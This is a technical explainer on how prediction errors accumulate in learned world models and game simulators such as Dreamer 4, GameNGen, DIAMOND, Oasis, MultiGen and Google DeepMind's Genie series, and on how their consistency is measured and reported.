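The value function also depends on recorded experience, though in the first Dreamer it did so only indirectly. It learned from imagined rewards rather than the returns the agent had actually received, but the imagined rollouts started in recorded states, and the network that predicted the rewards had learned from recorded ones. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues made the dependence more direct by also training the value function on recorded sequences with their real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined sequences.

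The policy can still exploit the model's errors, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns. Like MBPO's agent, the first three Dreamers keep collecting real experience, which can expose behavior that works only in the model. The dam operator can't rely on new experience to do this. If a new release rule pushes the reservoir to levels nobody has recorded, Dreamer has no starting states there, and the real outcomes that would correct the model are years away.

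### When the rules change

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tested agents under unfamiliar dynamics in a simple world, a row of 32 cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then a rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and the agent doesn't know which one applies. Its goal is to turn every cell to 0 within 32 steps. The agents trained on one set of rules and were then tested on 30 others, with the same controls and goal.

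One of the agents used a world model in the style of DreamerV3. Its one-step error was slightly higher on the new rules (0.15) than on the familiar ones (0.12). In rollouts, the error grew about fourfold by step 16. Extending the imagined horizon beyond 10 steps helped little on the new rules. Pan doesn't define the unit of error. If it is the share of wrong cells, a fourfold rise takes it to around 0.5 or 0.6, which is no better than tossing a coin for each cell.

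The agent reached the goal in 6.2% of episodes under familiar rules and 3.6% under new ones. A planner that knew the true rule succeeded in 18.7% of episodes. A stronger planner could do better, since this one looked only 8 steps ahead and tried only 512 action sequences at a time. A controller that kept a list of candidate rules and updated their probabilities after every step succeeded in 20.2% of episodes under the new rules. The observations therefore contained enough information to do much better than the agent did, at least for a controller whose list already included the right kind of rule.

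The result is weaker evidence against Dreamer in particular. Every standard learning method in the main comparison succeeded only 3.6% to 5.6% of the time on the new rules, and all had lost a similar amount when the rules changed. Pan also used his own implementation and trained it for only 200,000 steps. The gap to the planner may be smaller than it looks, since the planner solved only 2 of 30 new rules in a separate check that allowed one attempt at each. Still, the error measurements illustrate a failure of response accuracy that barely shows up in one-step error.

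### How Dreamer 4 limits the build-up of error

Dreamer 4's agent cannot correct its world model by acting in the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, and it did not interact with the game until the final tests. They also replaced the RSSM, which runs fast but is hard to scale to varied data, with a large transformer that generates video by diffusion.

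The model works on compressed frames. It starts a new frame as random noise x₀ and removes the noise in stages until it reaches a clean frame x₁. In between, the frame is a mixture,

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁,

where τ rises from 0 to 1. During training, each frame in a sequence gets its own random value of τ, an idea from an earlier method called Diffusion Forcing. The model therefore learns to work from a damaged history. When it generates video, it adds a little noise to its own past frames, which makes it less sensitive to small mistakes in them.

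Dreamer 4's network also predicts the clean frame directly, and its training loss measures the error on that frame. Many diffusion models instead predict the difference x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise to the clean frame. This target contains the noise, so the network has to produce a lot of fine random detail. Hafner and colleagues suspect that small errors in this detail accumulate from frame to frame.

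Some training sequences have 256 frames, which is longer than the 192-frame context window. If every sequence fit within the window, the window would always include the start of a video, and the model could come to depend on that start.

To measure the effect of each change, the researchers trained each version for 48 hours and generated 1,024 videos of 384 frames (about 19 seconds) each. They cut the videos into 16-frame clips and compared these with real footage using FVD, where lower is better. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

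| Version | FVD |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 64 denoising stages per frame | 306 |
| Only 4 stages, for speed | 875 |
| Training that makes one large stage match two smaller ones | 329 |
| Network predicts the clean frame | 326 |
| Training measures error on the clean frame | 151 |
| More weight on lightly noised frames | 102 |
| Finished model, after further changes | 57 |

Predicting the clean frame made almost no difference until the training error was also computed on that frame. Putting the old target and error measure back into the finished model raised its FVD from 57 to 124. The test pools early and late clips, so it doesn't separate drift from general image quality. Hafner and colleagues write that predicting clean frames allows good rollouts "of arbitrary length", but this experiment stops at 19 seconds.

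### Playing inside the model

To test how accurately the model responded, the researchers had a human play inside it with a mouse and keyboard. The player saw a starting frame and received one of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, riding a boat, or looking away from an object and back. The tasks take many hundreds of actions, so at 20 steps per second they last tens of seconds.

The player completed 14 of the 16 tasks in Dreamer 4. In the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, the player completed 5, and in two other models none. After the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that nobody had built would appear. Oasis generated what often follows a few blocks in recorded play instead of the result of the player's actions.

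This is better evidence of response accuracy than an FVD score. But a human player watches the screen and adjusts, like a controller that keeps taking new measurements, so the player can complete the task even if the model makes many small mistakes. Nobody replayed the same actions in the real game to see where the two would diverge. The researchers also chose the tasks themselves.

A different experiment did compare the model with real recordings, but for only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. The researchers trained the model on all the video but included the player's actions for only 100 hours of it. On a scale from 0% for a model trained without actions to 100% for one trained with all of them, its PSNR reached 85%. They then included actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes and tested the model in the Nether and the End, two regions with different scenery and materials, where it reached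 76%. So the model can predict the effect of a key press in places where its training data included no recorded actions. It still needed ordinary video of those places, since its predictions in the Nether were poor when it was trained without any footage from there.

The context window covers 9.6 seconds, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 seconds in earlier Minecraft models. Hafner and colleagues report that the model's consistency is limited to that span. Items in the player's inventory sometimes become unclear or change over time. In a game about collecting materials, these are serious state errors, even if the rest of the picture looks right.

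### Diamonds from recordings alone

Hafner and colleagues first trained the agent to copy the players' actions and predict rewards. They then improved the policy on imagined rollouts that started from recorded sequences, using a value function and the same kind of return formula as before. The paper does not give the length of these rollouts. A penalty keeps the policy close to the players' behaviour, which limits how much it can exploit the model's errors.

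Half of the training sequences show a player completing one of the tasks. To keep the model from predicting success too readily, the researchers left these sequences out when training its predictions of the world. They also let the current task influence those predictions only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the model might have learned that an agent with the task "mine a diamond" tends to find one.

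The finished agent played 1,000 real 60-minute games, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of games in which it obtained each item, before and after training on imagined rollouts.

| Item | Copying players only | After imagined rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
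| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The agent found only seven diamonds in 1,000 games, but no earlier agent had found any after learning from recordings alone. The 12-percentage-point rise in the success rate for the iron pickaxe is more reliable evidence. The two agents share a world model, so the gain comes from practising in it. The model must have been accurate enough for that practice to improve behaviour in the real game.

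The world model did not need to be accurate for long. Successful games took an average of 20.7 minutes, or nearly 25,000 steps, to reach a diamond. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away (less than a minute) counts for only 5% of its value. Neither the rollouts nor the value function could have connected the first log to the diamond. The researchers supplied that connection by training the agent with a separate reward for each task, from mining logs to mining diamonds, and giving it the tasks in a fixed order during the test.

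DreamerV3's earlier success at finding diamonds fits the same pattern. It had no human recordings, so it had to discover a sequence of 12 items by playing. It earned rewards along the way and kept testing its policy in the game for up to 100 million steps. It found diamonds in every training run. The two versions' results aren't comparable, because DreamerV3 had simplified crafting commands and direct information about its inventory.

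### Work since Dreamer 4

Several projects in 2026 address the problem of a policy that moves away from the data its world model was trained on. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes one called World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies in a video model and feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the model's training. It does this because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. Another, Horizon Imagination, generates several future frames in parallel so that longer rollouts take less computation, though this doesn't by itself make the later steps more accurate.

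*Dream to Remember* (2026), a study of robots that learn one task after another, trained policies on imagined rewards in one world model but not in a second, A2World. The researchers judged A2World too inaccurate to optimise a policy inside it, and used it only for rehearsal rollouts of a fixed length.

*DreamTest* (2026) uses an RSSM to predict whether an already trained agent will fail in a given situation, without running the real environment. A value function can't serve this purpose in the same way. The model starts from a description of the initial conditions instead of a recorded image. It then has to generate a whole episode, including the agent's own actions, and predict when the episode ends and whether it ends in failure. The researchers had to adapt the RSSM for each of these steps because training a policy in Dreamer doesn't require them in that form.

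## GameNGen: a neural network that plays DOOM

Dreamer trains its policies on short rollouts that start in recorded states. A playable game can't keep returning to recordings, so once the player starts, the model has to generate each new frame from its own earlier frames until the player stops. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes GameNGen, a system developed mainly at Google that does this for minutes at a time. GameNGen simulates DOOM, a 1993 shooting game, with a neural network in place of the game's program. The network has no code for walls, monsters or ammunition, and only generates the next frame.

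### From image generator to game engine

The researchers first needed far more recordings of play than they could easily collect from people, so they trained an agent by reinforcement learning. Because they wanted varied play more than a high score, they rewarded the agent for hitting enemies, picking up items and reaching new areas, and saved all its play, from its first random moves to its most skilled games. GameNGen learned from 70 million examples of this play.

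The network began as Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public model that generates images from text. Valevski and colleagues replaced the text input with the player's last 64 actions and added the last 64 frames, which cover 3.2 seconds at 20 frames per second. An encoder compresses each 320 × 240 frame into latent codes, using four numbers for every 8 × 8 block of pixels. The network starts the next frame as random noise, removes the noise in four stages, and passes the result to a decoder that turns it into pixels. Each stage takes 10 milliseconds and the decoder another 10, so a frame takes 50 milliseconds on one of Google's TPU chips.

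The researchers retrained the decoder separately to sharpen small details, such as the digits in the status bar. Only the latent codes go back into the model for the next prediction, so the decoder's mistakes can't accumulate.

### A player who stands still

GameNGen's training used teacher forcing, so the past frames in the model's input always came from recordings of the real game. To show how this affects a rollout, the researchers ran a model for 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while the player stood still. The picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 steps, even though each frame should have looked almost exactly like the one before.

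The likely reason is that past frames are always clean in training, so the network can predict much of the next frame by copying their details. In a rollout it also copies the flaws in its own earlier frames, and every step adds a few more. In the error recursion, L is close to 1, so errors accumulate even though nothing in the scene magnifies them. After about a second, the train-test mismatch probably raises the one-step error as well.

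To reduce drift, Valevski and colleagues added random noise to the latent codes of past frames during training, but still trained the network to predict the clean next frame. A network that copied its input would copy the noise too and score badly, so it had to learn to correct the past frames while predicting from them. The amount of noise varied at random from zero to a fixed maximum, and the network received this amount, rounded to one of ten levels, as an extra input.

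Telling the network the noise level matters because a speckled wall could be either a damaged picture of a smooth wall or an accurate picture of a rough one. Given the noise level, the network can rely more on a clean history and less on a damaged one. Developers can choose how much noise to add to the generated frames during play. Valevski and colleagues found that rollouts improved greatly even when they added none, so a large part of the benefit comes from training.

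The researchers compared a model trained with noise to one trained without it, each for 200,000 steps, on 512 recorded trajectories that neither had seen. Each model followed the recorded actions for 64 steps (3.2 seconds). Without noise, quality dropped quickly after 10 to 20 frames. LPIPS, the perceptual distance from the true frame, rose fast, and PSNR, the pixel-by-pixel score, fell. With noise, both changed much more slowly. However, even the 64th generated frame still had one true frame in its context window, so the test didn't measure quality once the context contained only generated frames.

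When the researchers edited the starting frames by hand, GameNGen ignored small local changes, which they attribute to the noise training. Larger edits often worked. For example, a monster pasted in from a later level would move, shoot and hurt the player. A network that has learned to remove small flaws may also remove small details that are correct, which is the trade-off between drifting and forgetting that *Frame Context Packing and Drift Prevention in Next-Frame-Prediction Video Diffusion Models* describes. *ART•V* (2023), an earlier text-to-video system, improved with added noise only up to a point, after which its FVD got worse.

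Noise also does not always stop the decay. *VideoPanda* (2025), a paper on generating panoramic video, compared models trained with and without noise over 51 frames. The colours became increasingly saturated in the model trained without noise. The picture stayed much better in the model trained with noise, but it still got worse.

### Sharp frames from the wrong place

The repair can make a frame look more like normal DOOM, but it can't correct a normal-looking frame that shows the wrong part of the game. If the simulated player has turned two degrees too far, the picture contains no flaw to remove, so the next frame will start from the wrong angle.

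This is the kind of error that Valevski and colleagues observed. In a rollout, the simulated player moves slightly faster or slower than the real one, and the differences add up until the two views no longer line up. The main measurements are:

| Frame tested | Recordings | History given to the model | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next one | Agent's play | True frames | 29.4 |
| The next one | Human play | True frames | 25.1 |
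| One after 3 seconds | Human play | Mostly its own frames | 19.0 |

PSNR is logarithmic, and on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 these scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 9, 14 and 29. Part of the fall from 29.4 to 19.0 therefore comes from testing on human play, which differs from the agent's play. On human play alone, the pixel error roughly doubles over three seconds of rollout.

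A second model, trained on recordings of a player who pressed keys at random, predicted the next frame nearly as well as GameNGen, scoring 24.4 against 25.1. After three seconds the gap had widened to 16.8 against 19.0, so the one-step score was a poor guide to performance over longer rollouts. The gap was largest at a medium distance from the start of the level, which the random player had presumably seldom reached. The two models were almost equal close to the start, and both did badly far away.

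Ten people compared short clips of the simulation with clips of the real game and tried to pick the real one. They chose correctly 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then cut 3-second clips from sessions that had already lasted 5 to 10 minutes, or 6,000 to 12,000 steps. In 150 comparisons with these clips, the raters picked the real game 50% of the time.

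The raters saw no obvious decay, whereas the unmodified version of the method failed within two seconds. Their votes don't show that the simulation became more realistic as it went on, because chance alone could easily move the result by 8 percentage points if each of the 150 pairs received one vote.

The raters' guesses are compatible with the falling PSNR because PSNR measures trajectory accuracy here, while the raters judged only plausibility. By the sixth minute, the simulated player could be in a different room from the real one, with different health and monsters, and the clip would look just as convincing. Valevski and colleagues report no comparison with the true trajectory beyond the first few seconds.

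GameNGen's developers, who knew the system's weaknesses, also warn that they could often identify the real game "after just a few seconds of play". Unlike a rater, who can only watch, a player can test a simulation by turning round or trying something odd.

### What lasts longer than three seconds

GameNGen receives just over three seconds of history as input, yet players can keep the same weapons and a sensible ammunition count for minutes. The original game keeps its full state in memory and shows only part of it on screen. GameNGen has no such store, so the screen has to hold the state as well as display it. The health and ammunition counts appear in every frame, and the model can copy them forward or lower them after a hit or a shot. A count can last indefinitely this way, as long as it stays visible and the model never miscopies it.

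The model has to infer anything that is off the screen. It can infer the player's location from the view, and the health and ammunition counts suggest whether the player has already defeated the enemies in an area, since a player who finished a fight with little ammunition left has probably won it. These inferences are often good enough, but the model has no record of the fight, and Valevski and colleagues say it is easy to create situations where three seconds of history is not enough.

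Giving the model more past frames barely helped beyond the first few. In versions trained with different context lengths, PSNR was 20.9 with one frame, 22.0 with two and 22.3 with four, but only 22.4 with 64. *MultiGen* (Po, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a later DOOM model, where PSNR rose from 27.6 with two frames to 29.8 with eight and 30.0 with 32.

Two frames show how things are moving, which is usually enough to predict most of the next frame. Older frames matter when a player comes back to a room, but this happens too rarely to have much effect on an average over all frames. Even a history of 64 frames is too short to cover most returns. Valevski and colleagues conclude that a longer memory would probably need a different architecture or training method.

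### An enemy that appears because the player shoots

If the player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may generate an enemy, although shooting doesn't create enemies in the real game. The agent in the recordings usually fired when enemies were present, so shooting became a sign that an enemy was there.

This is a failure of response accuracy rather than drift, because it can occur in a single step from a clean history. Adding noise to the past frames won't prevent it, and more recordings of the same agent may only strengthen the association. The reservoir network could make the same mistake. If past operators opened the gates whenever forecasters expected heavy rain, the water may often have risen afterwards, and a network that saw only levels and gate settings might learn that opening the gates raises the water. Its next-day predictions could look excellent as long as the operators kept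 their habits, but they would be wrong on the days when someone tried a new release rule.

Recordings that include shots at nothing would help, and the agent's early random play supplies some. But the agent never explored all of the game's places and interactions, and Valevski and colleagues saw the model behave wrongly in the ones it missed. The model also needed more data to learn DOOM's rules than to learn its appearance. A version trained on 1 million examples could draw new viewpoints well, but players couldn't kill monsters in it.

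### DIAMOND and Oasis

Two other playable models from the same year had similar problems. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, an agent that learns Atari games inside a diffusion model. Its developers found that drift depended heavily on what the diffusion network learns to predict. They trained two versions on 100,000 frames of Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, and ran them for up to 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play.

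One version learned to predict the noise in a frame. When a frame is almost pure noise, a network can predict the noise well by returning its input, so it learns little about the clean picture. With ten or fewer denoising stages, the poor early estimates damaged the finished frame, and the model soon drifted from realistic images. The other version learned to predict the clean picture whenever noise dominated, and it stayed stable even with a single denoising stage. Dreamer 4's developers later made a similar change for a similar reason.

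Alonso and colleagues also trained a larger model on 87 hours of human play on one map of the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. The model remained stable for hundreds of steps (tens of seconds of the original game), but was more likely to drift in parts of the map that players rarely visit. When a player walked up to a wall, the wall could fill the view until the model's short history contained nothing else. The model might then generate a different weapon or another part of the map.

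It also let players jump again in mid-air, because the recordings contained too few attempts for the model to learn that the game ignores the second key press. Alonso and colleagues expect more data and a larger model to fix many such errors, but not the lack of memory.

Decart and Etched developed Oasis, the Minecraft model that did poorly in the comparison with Dreamer 4. *Oasis* (2024) describes small imperfections that quickly "snowball into glitched frames". To limit this, the developers varied the noise on past frames while generating each new one. They add noise in the early denoising stages to keep old errors from spreading, then gradually remove it in the later stages so that the model can still pick up fine details from earlier frames. *Playing with Transformer at 30+ FPS via Next-Frame Diffusion* (2025), another Minecraft project, also adds a little noise to generated frames during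 play.

Decart reports that Oasis sometimes produces hazy pictures and then recovers. The pictures look plausible again after the recovery, but they may not show the same scene. The developers list poor memory over long periods and imprecise control of the player's inventory among the remaining problems.

### Walking away and coming back

Later researchers have measured this loss directly. For *LoopNav*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2025) recorded a computer-controlled player walking through Minecraft villages from one point to another and back. Each model received frames from the outward trip and had to generate the return. The score is based on how many objects, such as buildings and trees, appear in roughly the right place in the frame, and a perfect match scores 1.

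| Distance of the outward trip | Oasis | DIAMOND | WorldMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 blocks | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| About 15 blocks | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| About 30 blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| About 50 blocks | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Oasis and DIAMOND had access to only 32 past frames. WorldMem, which builds on Oasis, can retrieve relevant views from a store of earlier ones. This helped a great deal on short trips but not on the longest. The comparison between models is rough because Lian and colleagues trained DIAMOND on their own village recordings but used Oasis as released, and because scores varied widely between trips.

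Over the same distances, Oasis's score on SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, stayed between 0.33 and 0.37. A model can keep producing convincing village scenes after they stop matching the original village. The object score can also miss this failure, because on some of the longest routes the player left the village and models got credit for matching grass and sky.

A longer trip also means a longer rollout, so a low score may come from missing information or from accumulated errors. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with two tests. In one, each model received a true history and generated only the last short turn back towards a familiar scene. In the other, the model generated the entire trip. With a true history, Matrix-Game 3.5 reproduced the layout of a scene from a new viewpoint better than the five other models tested, but it ranked seventh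 of eight when it generated the whole trip. The tests use different scenes and scoring methods, but a change that large suggests that the model can retrieve what it saw and that errors made along the way spoil the result.

### Keeping the state outside the picture

Po and colleagues later built MultiGen, a DOOM model that stores a map of the level's walls as line segments, along with the player's position and direction. At each step it calculates how far away the walls are in every direction the player can see, and the image model uses these distances to generate the frame. A small network then updates the player's position. The walls can't drift because nothing in the rollout changes them.

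The researchers compared it with a model built like GameNGen over 256 generated frames, or about 13 seconds at 20 frames per second. Both followed the actions in a recording of the real game.

| PSNR | First 128 frames | Last 128 frames |
|---|---|---|
| GameNGen-style model | 20.2 | 17.3 |
| Map supplied as a picture (ControlNet) | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| MultiGen | 20.1 | 18.6 |

The map made no difference at first, when recent frames still contained most of the necessary information, but it helped later. Supplying the map as a picture barely improved PSNR. The map seems to help only in a form that specifies what should be visible from the player's position.

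MultiGen starts with the correct map, so it doesn't have to infer and store the level's layout. But it preserves only what the map contains, so textures and small objects can still change when the player returns to a room. Small errors in the estimated position can also build up.

Video models preserve walls more easily than objects that change. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports tests of 23 models in which something in the scene changes and the camera turns away and back. All 23 did worst with objects that changed without moving, such as a lamp being switched off. The object might return in its old state or vanish, while the room around it stayed the same.

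Scores on such tests need careful interpretation. *MemoBench* (2026) found that some models got inflated consistency scores by hardly moving the camera. *World Observer* (2026) points out that several benchmarks use an AI model to judge whether an object's return looks natural, which can't establish where the object went while out of view. Such a judge has much the same limitation as GameNGen's raters.

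Some newer game models therefore predict hidden quantities as well as pixels. StatePlay, one of several covered in the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), predicts health, meters and timers alongside each frame. The survey finds that such additions improve the quantities they track, but that none supports a claim that the whole game state is correct. Other recent systems have gone back to computing what happens next with an ordinary game engine, and use the video model only to draw it.

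## Genie: from seconds to minutes of consistent worlds

GameNGen simulates an existing game, so researchers can compare the simulation with a recording of the game and see where they differ. Genie, a series of world models from Google DeepMind, generates explorable worlds from a user's text description or picture, so there is no original to compare them with. DeepMind instead describes how long a world stays *consistent*, meaning roughly that it keeps matching what it has already shown. That time has grown from seconds to minutes, but the published figures refer to several different things, and some seem to contradict each other.

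### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

Genie 1, from 2024, generated two-dimensional worlds at about one frame per second, which is far too slow to play. DeepMind explained how it worked in a detailed research paper. According to Kowatek's *Google’s Genie 2 “world model” reveal leaves more questions than answers*, DeepMind published no such paper when it announced Genie 2 that December.

Genie 2 turned a single image into a 3D world that responded to a keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) claim consistency for "up to a minute", though most of their examples last 10 to 20 seconds. The examples come from the full model, which was too slow for live play. A distilled version, trained to imitate the full one with less computation, ran in real time at lower quality, but the examples don't show how long its worlds stayed consistent.

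Genie 3 made real-time play the normal mode, at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) write in *Genie 3* that its worlds remain "largely consistent for several minutes", with a visual memory that reaches back as far as one minute. That is 1,440 frames, whereas GameNGen had a context of 64 frames, or about three seconds.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and speech, and users can change the world by typing instructions as they explore. The *Genie 4* page lists drift among the model's limitations: "Visual details and object permanence can shift or drift over time." (Object permanence means that things continue to exist while nobody is looking at them.) The problem becomes more noticeable in longer simulations, when the user moves around a scene, and after several complex edits.

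Long simulations and movement probably bring the familiar problems of accumulated error and lost information, while an edit makes the user's instruction conflict with the earlier frames. If the user changes summer to winter, those frames still show green trees, and the model has to keep each tree's position but change its colour. The model would undo the edit if it copied the earlier frames too closely, but it could generate a different forest if it relied on them too little.

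### What the minutes refer to

The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice Genie 3's limit. This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's earlier claim of "several minutes" for Genie 3. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) describes the doubling as an increase in the maximum length of an experience.

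The second description fits the other figures better. Google opened Genie 3 to some subscribers in January 2026 through Project Genie, an experimental browser-based tool. Sessions could then last only 60 seconds, according to kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4*, so two minutes is double that limit.

| Model | Claimed consistency | Visual memory | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|---|
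| Genie 2 | Up to 1 minute; most examples 10–20 seconds | Claimed, but DeepMind gave no duration | No figure |
| Genie 3 | "Several minutes" | Up to 1 minute | 60 seconds in Project Genie, later 3 minutes |
| Genie 4 | Up to 2 minutes, in one press report | No figure | "A few minutes" according to DeepMind; about 2 minutes in press reports |

In November 2026, Google's *Genie 4 is now available* announced the longer sessions for Genie 3 and recommended it to users who want "longer runs". So Genie 3 now offers longer sessions than Genie 4, its more realistic successor.

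Google might set a session cap according to the cost of computation or the number of users it expects, so the cap doesn't measure accuracy. Genie 3 may have been able to run past the earlier 60-second cap without failing, and under the three-minute cap, the third minute may be worse than the first. Users can also now link several worlds into a longer journey. Three linked three-minute worlds give nine minutes of exploration, but they form a nine-minute rollout only if each world continues from the state in which the last one ended. Google doesn't explain in its announcement what carries over from one world to the next.

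Differences in terminology may not explain every conflict. TechSpot reports that Google, in a talk at the Game Developers Conference, said Genie 3 stays consistent for around a minute, after which the scene quickly breaks down. This is hard to reconcile with several minutes of consistency. The speaker may have been applying a game developer's stricter standard, or referring to the model's visual memory, though a scene breaking down is a worse failure than the model forgetting what lies behind the player.

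DeepMind's own descriptions conflict too. *Create your own worlds*, its page about Genie 3, says that the environments can handle sustained interaction "without degrading", but also that inaccuracies tend to increase the longer a world runs. The second statement is more believable, since DeepMind lists the same problem for Genie 4.

It also agrees with an informal trial by Starling Lab (2026), a group at Stanford that used Genie 3 to build a scene of the American Dust Bowl from a photograph. The lighting, buildings and layout seemed coherent for about 30 seconds. As the user kept moving, textures softened and shapes became less definite. This is one person's impression of one scene, but the picture decayed well within the model's one-minute memory, so the memory limit alone can't explain the decay.

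### Looking back over a minute of frames

DeepMind has outlined how Genie 2 works. Like GameNGen, the model generates compressed frames one at a time by diffusion. Its network is a transformer trained on a large collection of videos rather than recordings of a single game.

Genie 2 also uses classifier-free guidance to strengthen the player's control. In the usual form of this method, the network makes two predictions, p_a with the action and p₀ without it, and combines them as

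p = p₀ + w(p_a − p₀).

The difference p_a − p₀ is the network's estimate of what the action changes, and a weight w above 1 exaggerates it. The model then responds more strongly to a key press, but the response can still be wrong. If a model has learned that shooting makes enemies appear, as GameNGen had, guidance could strengthen that mistake.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe what Genie 3 has to do but not its architecture. The model generates each frame from the world's description, the user's actions and the growing sequence of frames it has already generated. If the user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to use the relevant information from a minute earlier, several times per second. At 24 frames per second, it has about 42 milliseconds for each frame. In a standard transformer, the computation needed to attend to past frames grows in proportion to the number stored,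 so each new frame would need 60 times as much after a minute as after a second. This may be why Genie 3's memory is limited to about a minute, although DeepMind doesn't give the reason.

A world can stay consistent for several minutes even though the model's memory covers only one, partly because much of a scene stays in view. The style of the buildings, the weather and the character's clothes appear in nearly every frame, so the model can copy them forward, just as GameNGen copies the ammunition count. Places that the player leaves are harder to keep consistent. Suppose she sees a house with a red door and walks away 30 seconds into the session. If she returns at 1:10, her last view of the house is 40 seconds old and still within the model's memory. If she returns at 2:00, that view is 90 seconds old, and the model may have to generate a new house. A player who never turned back could finish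 the same session without noticing any inconsistency.

Returning often would keep the house in the model's one-minute memory, but its details could still change. On each return, the model generates the house from its own latest picture of it, which it generated from an earlier picture. To take invented numbers, if every return preserved 95% of the details and the losses were independent, about 77% would remain after five returns. A place can therefore change over longer periods even if the player never leaves it for a full minute.

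Other techniques avoid this problem by storing the scene. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that stores the colour and density of every point in a space, and Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. A program can then draw the scene from any angle, and the stored scene stays the same when the viewer moves away. Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast these methods with Genie 3, which has no explicit 3D representation. They describe Genie 3's consistency as "emergent", which suggests that the model learned it in training, without a component designed to provide it.

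Genie 3's developers argue that generating a world frame by frame makes it more dynamic, and their examples of moving water and living animals support this. The drawback is that nothing in the system fixes where a wall is. MultiGen, the DOOM model that draws its frames from a stored map, can't move a wall by mistake. Someone testing Genie 3 also has no map to check, so they have to judge from the pictures whether a wall has moved.

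### A language model that directs the scene

Genie 4 adds supervision from outside the video model, using Google's general-purpose Gemini models. Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the generated frames, divides a requested event into steps and checks whether each step has happened, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026). If the user intervenes, Gemini revises the plan. Another model, Gemini Omni, helps keep the world's appearance and behaviour realistic.

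A supervisor of this kind could limit drift because it can store information as text. Suppose a user asks for a waiter to carry three glasses to a table. After a minute, the video model may generate the wrong number of glasses, since glasses leave the view and small shapes blur. The text "three glasses, two delivered" stays the same, and Gemini can compare it with the latest frames. If the third glass is missing, Gemini can prompt Genie to bring it in. Without the written plan, the video model would continue from the scene with two glasses.

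The error recursion gives a rough idea of how much this might help. Let the error be the scene's departure from what the simulation has already established. Each frame adds e, and L = 1, so old errors neither grow nor shrink. Every k frames, a checker cuts the accumulated error to a fraction ρ of its size. If E is the level just before a check once the process has settled, then E = ρE + ke, which gives

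E = ke/(1 − ρ).

If e = 0.001, on a scale where 1 makes the scene useless, the error without checks reaches 2.88 after two minutes, or 2,880 frames at 24 frames per second. If a check every second halves the error, it never exceeds 0.048. But if the checker can't detect a tenth of each new error, that part keeps growing. It exceeds the remaining detectable error after about 18 seconds and reaches 0.288 after two minutes. Frequent checks reduce only the detectable error, so faults that the checker can't detect make up a growing share of what remains.

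Some of those faults occur off camera, where Gemini can't inspect them. When the player returns to a room, Gemini can detect a change only if it recorded the relevant detail earlier. Gemini may miss other faults because both models make the same error. If they were trained on similar videos, both may predict the wrong speed for a heavy swinging door, much as the networks in NEUBAY's ensemble can all make the same mistake. DeepMind's Genie 4 page doesn't compare simulations with and without Gemini, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

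A supervisor that follows a plan can also make a simulation less useful as a test. In DeepMind's robotics demonstration, another model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. SMARTmania's *Genie 4* describes a simulated humanoid robot playing draughts this way. If a caption specifies that the robot picks up a piece, Genie is more likely to show the piece being lifted, whether or not a real robot's fingers could have gripped it. Success then shows that the video model followed the caption, but it is weak evidence that a real robot could do the task.

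Dreamer 4 was designed to prevent a similar problem by letting the agent's task affect the predicted world only through the agent's actions. Genie 3 worked the same way when DeepMind tested it with SIMA, an agent that follows natural-language instructions in 3D worlds. SIMA received the goal and sent only movement commands to Genie, which simulated the results without access to the goal. A simulator that reliably produces requested events is useful for planning a film scene, but researchers testing a robot's plan need one in which the plan can fail.

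### Testing a world that has no original

DeepMind's announcements of Genie 2 and Genie 3 and its Genie 4 page give durations and selected examples, but no curve of error against time. In one Genie 3 example, the trees beside a building look the same after going out of view and coming back. Parker-Holder and colleagues informally checked Genie 2 by instructing SIMA to turn around and to go behind a house, but they give no score for either test.

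Trajectory accuracy has no meaning for a fictional world, because there is no true trajectory. Starling Lab points out that Genie 3 never generates places the user doesn't visit or look at. The first view behind a church, for example, can therefore be judged only on whether it is plausible. A second view can contradict the first, so the natural test of consistency is to return to the same place.

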